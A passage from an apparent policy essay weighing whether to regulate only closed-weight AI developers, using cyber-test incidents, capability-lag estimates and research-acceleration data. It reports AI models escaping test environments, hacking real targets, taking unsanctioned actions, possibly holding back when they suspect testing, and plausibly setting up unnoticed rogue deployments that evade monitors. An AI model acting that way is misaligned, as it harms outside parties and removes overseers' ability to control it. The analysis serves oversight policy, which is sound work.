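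It is much harder to infer that open-weight models are safer in this respect, because closed models are also the most capable ones, and capability may be what matters. AISI's researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each generation, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. This fits with the danger appearing first in the most capable models, which for now are closed. It supports regulating closed developers first, but gives no reason to exempt an open-weight model that reaches the same level of capability.

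All eight models were closed, but their behaviour varied widely. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, Anthropic's later Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Whether a model is open or closed cannot explain differences between closed models from the same company. Training might explain them, but Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were being tested and may have held back for that reason.

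The way these cases came to light also makes closed-model incidents more likely to be found. Closed developers and the institutes that work with them run many tests of this kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models in AISI's study of cheating in security tests came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The large developers can also search their own records afterwards and report incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the January incident. After finding it, the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

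The developer of an open-weight model has no such records when other people run the model on their own machines. Kimi K3's escape became public because an outside tester chose to publish it. A business whose downloaded agent broke into another company might not notice, or might not disclose it. The victim might not be able to tell what kind of model was responsible either. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not know whether the attacker was a closed or an open-weight model. It found out because OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests and came forward.

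The sample is also very small, and the incidents are not independent. One outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred. Irregular made an error before Meta's incident, and it made the same error with some OpenAI models, which then hacked a real target, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. A few configuration errors by a few testers may therefore account for many of the incidents.

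AISI's 122 runs are not much help in comparing closed and open-weight models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. AISI did not name those five, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out, so readers cannot tell whether any was open-weight. The five also averaged only about nine runs each, and a model that took unsanctioned actions as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would get through nine runs without incident about three times in four.

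Kimi K3 also behaved more like OpenAI's models than the difference in harm suggests. Both left their test environments to look for answers. Kimi K3 found its answers on a public page, whereas OpenAI's agents went after private data because they believed they needed it. The location of the answers could explain why only OpenAI's agents broke in. Kimi K3 may also have been less able to do so, since it scores well below the leading American models on offensive hacking (Cyber Security News, 2026). One reported escape is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

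Safeguards complicate the inference further, because the closed models did their damage without the protections included in the versions ordinary customers can buy. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software around its public product. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked its three main incidents. Anthropic does supply Mythos 5 to invited organisations without those filters. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides whether to add comparable protection, and the version of Kimi K3 that escaped is the one anyone can download. The incidents therefore give more cause for worry about an open-weight model in everyday use than about a closed model of equal ability.

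Some open-weight models may already be able to do this kind of damage. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, and an early version of Opus 4.6 caused Anthropic's January incident. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that does well on narrow tasks may not be able to sustain a long attack.

### A comparison that would settle it

A fair test would pair open and closed models of similar hacking ability and give them the same tasks, tools and simulated outsiders. Some tasks would need to be unsolvable within the rules, because tasks that no model had solved accounted for most of the activity at OpenAI. Each model would run once with no added safeguards and once with the protections its users normally have. The first run would show how the models themselves differ, and the second would better approximate the risk in practice.

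AISI already has most of what this requires. It could use its 100 scenarios to compare GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3 with a closed model of similar capability. AISI has already assessed Kimi K3 with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, although *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on what the model can do. If Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as planned, another useful comparison would be between that model and a closed one from the same company.

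Detecting a difference between attack rates of 7% and 1% with 80% power at the usual significance level would take roughly 170 runs of each model. If the open-weight and closed models in matched pairs attacked equally often, regulators could infer little about a model's behavior from whether its weights are open. A much lower attack rate among the open-weight models would support regulating only closed-source developers, a position that now lacks such evidence. Either result could be distorted if models suspect they are in a simulation, because they may then act differently. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

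Simulations would still leave out how often people run each model, what access they give it and who monitors it. To account for these factors, officials would need incident counts per hour of use from both closed developers and the cloud companies that host open-weight models, and all of them would have to search their records equally thoroughly. The federal task force's October instruction to report incidents went to AI laboratories. If only they respond, most newly reported cases will involve closed models, regardless of how often incidents occur with open-weight models.

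### The lesson that advocates of open weights drew

Hugging Face's response to the break-in gave supporters of open weights an argument. After closed models refused the task, its security staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed in-house. Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

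Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in a statement included in OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026) that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that "broad access to AI for every defender" was part of the answer. Hugging Face was more cautious in its account of the incident, writing that the refusals were not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

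OpenAI offered a different remedy by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders broader use of its models for security work. That could deal with the refusals, but defenders would still have to send sensitive data outside their company. A business outside the programme when an attack starts would also have to wait for OpenAI's approval.

The episode is good evidence against banning open-weight models, since a ban could have left Hugging Face without the tool that worked. It is weaker evidence against testing them before release, because GLM-5.2 would have been just as useful if a review had delayed its publication by a month. Attackers can also download the model, and the episode doesn't show whether they or defenders gain more from it.

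## Loss of control during development inside large laboratories

The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a security test, but the companies that build such models also use them every day to write code, run experiments and help train their successors. This everyday use is the basis of the strongest argument for regulating large closed developers first. A few companies have the most capable systems months before the public can try them. If those systems speed up a company's AI research enough, it could develop models its staff cannot oversee before it has released anything. Few other organisations could do this, because improving a good model takes a great deal of computing power.

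The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones:

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Companies use their strongest models internally before release | Observed |
| Those models do part of the companies' AI research | Measured, mostly by the companies |
| Research goes faster as a result | Estimated at Anthropic, with most of the key evidence withheld |
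| Faster research produces better models, which speed it up again | Forecast |
| Staff can no longer oversee the results | Forecast, with some early warning signs |
| Few outsiders have enough computing power to follow | Plausible, but not measured |

### How much research the models already do

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI measured its staff's use of AI agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Agents therefore put in about three-quarters of the working time, though not necessarily three-quarters of the useful work. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

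In November the company published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model.

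These are a company's figures about its own product, and the method has weaknesses. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range also involved at least one human intervention.

An outside measurement supports this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. They measured each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The companies have stronger unreleased models, so these results probably understate the capabilities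 available to their own researchers.

The models did much worse on METR's tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research also takes judgment. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. So far, the companies have a large and fast-improving workforce of AI agents that acts on human instructions.

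### Whether AI has sped up research

Agents can complete many tasks without speeding up a laboratory's progress, because researchers may spend the time they save checking the agents' work or waiting for experiments to finish. The main outside evidence of a real speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, Anthropic supplied internal data and METR interviewed employees, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was much of the reason. The estimate has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,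 2026).

The speed-up is hard to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared, but the unreleased models do not fit that pattern. A regulator that examined only released models might therefore have missed the speed-up.

The public also has to take much of this assessment on trust. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for believing that automation now drives most of the speed-up, the claim that matters most for self-improvement. METR says much of the withheld evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR takes no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models. Still, the finding went against some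 informed expectations, including those of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's statements show why access to private information matters. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a confidential version that METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

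The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic already has.

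A model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### From faster research to self-improvement

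Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has worked out what doubling the pace of progress would require. A company's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find methods that get more out of the same power. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if each source contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four while computing power still contributed one would require three from methods, or three times their original rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

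The search for better methods also has two inputs, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Without more computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

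Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which is consistent with the tenfold figure but is weak evidence for it. In May, when reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that employees find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. The tenfold figure also depends on Cotra's simple model and on METR's uncertain estimate of a doubling.

Recursive self-improvement would begin in earnest if better models kept speeding up the research that produces their successors. What Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. There are reasons to doubt this forecast. In Cotra's own model, good ideas become scarcer, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that computing power may constrain progress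 more over time. The models' weakness at judgment could be one such bottleneck. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

### Why oversight might fail

Faster research would make loss of control more likely if it outpaced human and automated oversight. When agents do three hours of work for every human hour, staff can read only a small part of it and must rely on automated monitors for the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can also become harder to monitor. If such a system helps write the code, tests and training data for its successor, an unnoticed flaw could carry over.

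Some evidence suggests that the problem has begun on a small scale. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents were plausibly both able and motivated to set up a "rogue deployment" on a minimal scale, in which some of them would keep working by themselves without staff noticing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR has also searched for ways to get past OpenAI's internal systems for monitoring agents.

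The words "plausibly" and "minimal" matter, because a few unnoticed agents on a company's servers are very different from a system that nobody can stop. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The company had missed earlier warnings, but it could still intervene when it decided to. The argument from self-improvement is that a developer might one day lose this ability, and no one has measured how close developers are to losing it.

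### Who else could do it

danielms argues that outsiders lack the computing power for self-improvement, and OpenAI's spending makes this plausible. By November the company's median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, roughly four times the August figure, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users ran up $23,000. These figures exclude experiments and training runs.

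However, having less computing power would probably slow a group down without stopping it. In Cotra's model, a group with the same labour as the leaders but one-hundredth of their computing power for experiments would find better methods a tenth as fast. A group with so little computing power would also struggle to match the leaders' labour, since running thousands of agents takes computing power too.

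Hedlin writes that the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing, whereas danielms thinks it is probably widening. They differ partly because Hedlin is comparing models that the public can use, while danielms compares open-weight models with the systems that frontier companies keep for themselves. Both could be right if those internal systems are getting further ahead of the models the companies release. The comparison with internal systems is more relevant to the risk of self-improvement, but outsiders have very little data for making it.

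### A review before release comes too late

The 30-day federal review takes place shortly before public release, which is a reasonable time to look for hacking abilities that customers might misuse. By then, however, the developer may have used the model for research for months, given it access to internal systems and let it help build its successor. The model could therefore have escaped or sabotaged that work before the review began.

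A company may also never release the model that matters most, as with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As AI becomes more useful for research, developers may have more reason to keep their best systems private. A rule that depends on release would then cover less of the danger. In a Brennan Center piece, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

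Officials could start earlier. The June executive order already lets a developer ask about a model that is still under development, and a binding rule could require a review before staff put a new model to work on research. But duties that continue throughout development suit this risk better, because a single review would cover the model only as it was on one date, while its training, tools and permissions kept changing.

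### Duties that fit the risk

An internal monitoring rule would require a developer to log what its agents do during training and research, limit their access and make sure a person can stop them. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the break-in and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A legal duty would keep such measures in place when competition makes them inconvenient. The September accord includes similar controls but no penalties.

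**Audits.** METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of this duty. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the case rested on a small staff survey with coarse questions. The later gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates came to light because METR could read both versions. However, Anthropic invited METR in and had the right to redact what it published. A law could give auditors access without an invitation and let officials see the full evidence, while keeping trade secrets from competitors. Audits would also have to be frequent, because if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between annual audits.

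Under an incident-reporting requirement, developers would report escapes, sabotage and unauthorised access by their own models, even when nobody outside the company was harmed. The federal task force has told laboratories to report incidents. A statute could define which incidents must be reported and set deadlines, which would make it harder for a company to treat an early warning as a minor fault.

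Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring, and an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would create much the same problem. In August, OpenAI required staff to run its Astra model in higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Officials could require the same of any developer whose unreleased models reach a similar level of capability.

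Officials could limit automated research by, for example, requiring a person to approve each large training run or capping the computing power that agents direct on their own. The SAFE AI Act, a bill under discussion, would similarly limit capability growth. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, which is a much lighter requirement than a limit.

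OpenAI's experience in August shows how easily researchers can work around a narrow limit. In the week after the new restrictions on Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, whose share rose by 17.2% and offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction moved a risky model into a safer environment, as intended, but barely reduced total training. A rule meant to slow research would have to cover a company's total computing power or its use of agents across all models.

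A general cap on automated research would also slow work on safety. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. An exemption for safety research might help, but regulators would find it hard to police because much of that research also makes models more capable.

### A large developer that plans to publish

The case for these duties is the same however a company intends to release its models, because the risk comes from capable systems, large amounts of computing power and heavy internal use. METR included Meta in its study of internal agents, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could lose control of such a model during training in the same ways as if it planned to sell access to it. A rule covering only closed-source developers would exempt Meta during the period when these duties can work.

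If anything, a plan to publish a model's weights is a reason to watch its development more closely, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published and so has to find any dangerous tendency before then.

In late 2026, a closed-only rule would largely reach the right companies, as its supporters can argue, because the strongest models are closed. A trigger based on capability or computing power would reach the same companies, and would still apply if one of them published its models' weights.

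### Agents that no developer can stop

Even if duties on closed developers led to good control inside a few companies, they would not cover agents built on downloaded models. If such an agent begins to act against its operator's wishes, the original developer cannot shut it down, and the operator may not notice in time. Someone could also deliberately set such an agent to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

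Open-weight models are less capable for now, which limits the harm, so this objection is stronger against a permanent exemption than against a closed-first policy. But if government slowed only the leading closed developers, others could catch up using open-weight models, which would weaken the reason for treating them differently. Slower progress at the frontier might also hold some open-weight developers back, because they would have less capable models to distill. It is uncertain which effect would be larger.

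### No agreed way to measure the risk

Evaluators can count how many software flaws a model exploits, but they have no comparable measure of loss of control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for telling whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on them. The companies' safety claims are also too general for an auditor to confirm or refute.

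Any law that required developers to prove their systems controllable would face a serious difficulty, because a company might pass every check while its models remained dangerous. An auditor could check only whether the company had monitors, kept logs and reported incidents. The same difficulty applies to open-weight developers, so it is not a reason to regulate only closed ones. It is a reason to favour duties that produce information over duties to meet a fixed safety standard, at least at first.

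Cotra would begin with outside investigations that publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors and independent scientists can judge the conclusions. Industry-wide standards would come later. Even the first stage will be hard. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had better access than outsiders usually get, but it could not publish most of the evidence behind its most important conclusions.

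## Cyber capability and the delay before open models match it

Hacking ability is easier to measure than loss-of-control risk. The capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, matters especially to the case for regulating only closed models. Until an open-weight model catches up, a rule for closed models covers every model with that ability. After that, anyone can download a model with the same ability, and the rule no longer affects who can use it.

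### How evaluators measure the lag

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an evaluator gives both the same tasks, finds a closed model that did about as well as the open-weight one, and counts the months between their releases. The most detailed public estimate is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

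One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. A person with general technical training can usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight typically require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

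The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. The delay of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others are further behind.

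AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and they lack the active defenders of a real network. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The method is also coarse because closed developers release a major model only every few months, which leaves an evaluator few dates to match an open-weight model to.

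CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. It used item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. GLM-5.2's cyber score was close to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of about four months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both institutes compared the same two models.

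Other estimates are close. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, 5.7 months behind. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be five to seven months behind. Estimates of the lag in general ability tend to be longer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model six months older in overall ability, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. An official who relied on the general figures would overestimate the time available to prepare for hacking.

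### Why the estimate may not hold for the newest abilities

AISI's figure shows how long open-weight models took to match closed models from the winter of 2025–26. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, released in July, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In July, open models were already at least three months behind in this ability, and nobody could yet put an upper limit on the lag.

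The delay also depends on how reliable a model has to be. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. A criminal who can afford to keep trying may care more about succeeding once than about the success rate. AISI calculated that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model.

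These comparisons measure maximum ability, which is different from the help an attacker can get. CAISI tested the American models without the filters that ordinary customers face. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. An attacker with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one, so the effective lag for that attacker could be close to zero.

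In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as those an open-weight model four months behind can handle, and 2.8 times as long if the open-weight model is seven months behind. Newer closed models have since exceeded that trend, so the same lag in months may now mean a larger difference in ability.

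### What a closed-only rule buys defenders

Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability on January 1, 2027, and goes straight into the 30-day federal review. On AISI's estimate, an open-weight model matches it between May 1 and August 1. (AISI counts from public release, which would make these dates about a month later.)

The rule helps defenders most in January, when officials test the model, the developer repairs weak safeguards, and trusted partners use the model to search their own systems for flaws. At that point, attackers have neither this model nor an open-weight equivalent. Some of this might happen without a rule, since Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April before any federal framework existed. The rule makes the most difference when the developer would otherwise have released its model immediately.

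The closed model is on sale with safeguards from February until an open-weight model matches it three to six months later. During that time, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws, while the developer watches for misuse and closes accounts. The lag creates this period even without a review. A review improves the safeguards, which are the main thing keeping the new ability from attackers during these months.

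Once the open-weight model is released, attackers can download it and remove its safeguards. Defenders keep the repairs they have made and what they have learned about the new kind of attack. But further restrictions on the closed model would do little to stop attackers, who could use the open-weight one instead, and would still hinder defenders who use the closed model lawfully. A rule covering only closed models would also give officials and partners no early access to the open-weight model, which might have different strengths.

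By then there will probably be a stronger closed model, and the cycle starts again. Over time, a closed-only rule covers whatever hacking ability appeared in the last few months, and everything older is free to download. The length of the lag determines how much it covers:

| Lag | Open-weight equal appears | Days from January 1 | Days left after the review | How much longer frontier tasks have become |
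|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | March 1, 2027 | 59 | 29 | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | May 1, 2027 | 120 | 90 | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | August 1, 2027 | 212 | 182 | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | January 1, 2028 | 365 | 335 | 5.9 times |

(The last column assumes that AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months continues.)

If the lag is two months, the review takes up half of the time before attackers can download an equally capable open model. Trusted partners would have all 59 days to find and repair their weaknesses, but a hospital or town council outside the group would have 29, and many organisations would struggle to do this in a month. Officials would have to choose between shortening the review and giving many more users early access. Restrictions on the closed model would be useful for only a few weeks after its launch.

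The closed-only rule looks much better if the lag is twelve months. For a year, every model with the dangerous ability would stay on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and the review would take only a twelfth of that time. Software makers could complete several rounds of repairs. By the time an open-weight model matched that ability, closed models would handle tasks almost six times as long as those the open model could handle, so defenders with access to closed models would have much better tools.

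### Whether defenders can use the time

The delay before open models catch up helps only to the extent that defenders use it, and software makers seem to be doing so. In November, Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

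A repair protects nobody until organisations install it, though. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that they can move as fast as attackers. In September he argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He has also warned that ideas for autonomous defence are not mature enough to rely on, and he expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. If he is right, a lag of four to seven months is enough for the largest software companies to repair their products but may be too short for most of their customers to install the repairs.

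### Which models attackers use

The NCSC reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets software send requests to a hosted model, so the resellers are selling access to models that run on someone else's servers, including closed ones. The agency did not say how much open models and resellers each contributed.

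The framework that most concerned the NCSC was ARTEX, a Chinese program for automated security testing. Its operator names a target, and several AI agents look for weaknesses, run hacking tools and check the results. Its developer withdrew the source code after attacks on South Korean banks, but copies survived. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted it (*Inside ARTEX*, 2026). *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers had counted 8,427 exposed control panels by December, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some may belong to legitimate testers, but the numbers show that withdrawing code achieves little once others have copied it.

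Ten of the servers Check Point examined had exposed their full databases by mistake, including the operators' conversations with their agents. The most common models in these databases were from the DeepSeek Flash family (Antipov, 2026, *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ*, in Russian). One operator sent agents against ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps. In two weeks, at a cost of $700 to $1,500, the agents stole more than 300 certificates, only three of which worked. Another operator spent $180 to $360 on a five-day operation that yielded about 6,000 working game accounts. A third tried to steal cryptocurrency from 292 targets and got nothing, although some of the models' outputs reported success.

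In these records, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the only model whose safeguards Check Point saw at work. When it refused, as Anthropic intended, the operator switched to Chinese models and carried on with little setback.

State-backed hackers have used similar tools. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group with links to China that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group targeted more than 200 organisations and conducted extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). No government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's attribution.

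The US government has confirmed the general trend. On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Days earlier, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI's technical description identifies ARTEX but not the models running inside it, so the warning is only weak evidence about the role of open-weight models, though it is strong evidence that AI-enabled attacks are happening.

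Hackers misuse closed models too. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the users had used AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to causing damage. In July, a researcher at Check Point told Defense One (2026) that hackers tend to try American models such as ChatGPT or Claude first. Members of one ransomware group had compared commercial models largely by how few restrictions they imposed.

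Some attackers get around a closed developer's controls by using other people's accounts. Check Point Research describes one operation that used Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, with no documented trick to defeat the safeguards. The operation also collected stolen login keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI providers, probably to make later crimes appear to come from the legitimate account holders. Other attackers combine open and closed models. Deepwatch found a suspected state campaign that used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out commands.

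None of this evidence reliably shows how much attackers use open models compared with closed ones. Anthropic can count only misuse of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* studied records that cloud-based tools such as Claude Code leave on attackers' machines, which makes closed models the easiest to detect. The ARTEX databases came from ten careless operators of one Chinese program, so they may overrepresent Chinese models. The safest reading is that attackers use whichever models are cheap and do not refuse their requests.

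An attacker can use an open-weight model without downloading it. DeepSeek and other companies sell access to DeepSeek's models, and an attacker who pays by the token is probably using such a service. The company hosting the model could cut that attacker off.

### Saxe's case against restricting closed models

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and computer security, thinks that restrictions on closed models make this problem worse. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

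1. The same model can help an attacker break into a system and a defender repair it, so what matters is who adopts it faster.
2. Defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and control the software under attack. They are also losing at present, which gives them a strong reason to adopt new tools.
3. Attackers already have open-weight models that are only a few months behind, and can make them more useful by removing the safety training and adding training in hacking.
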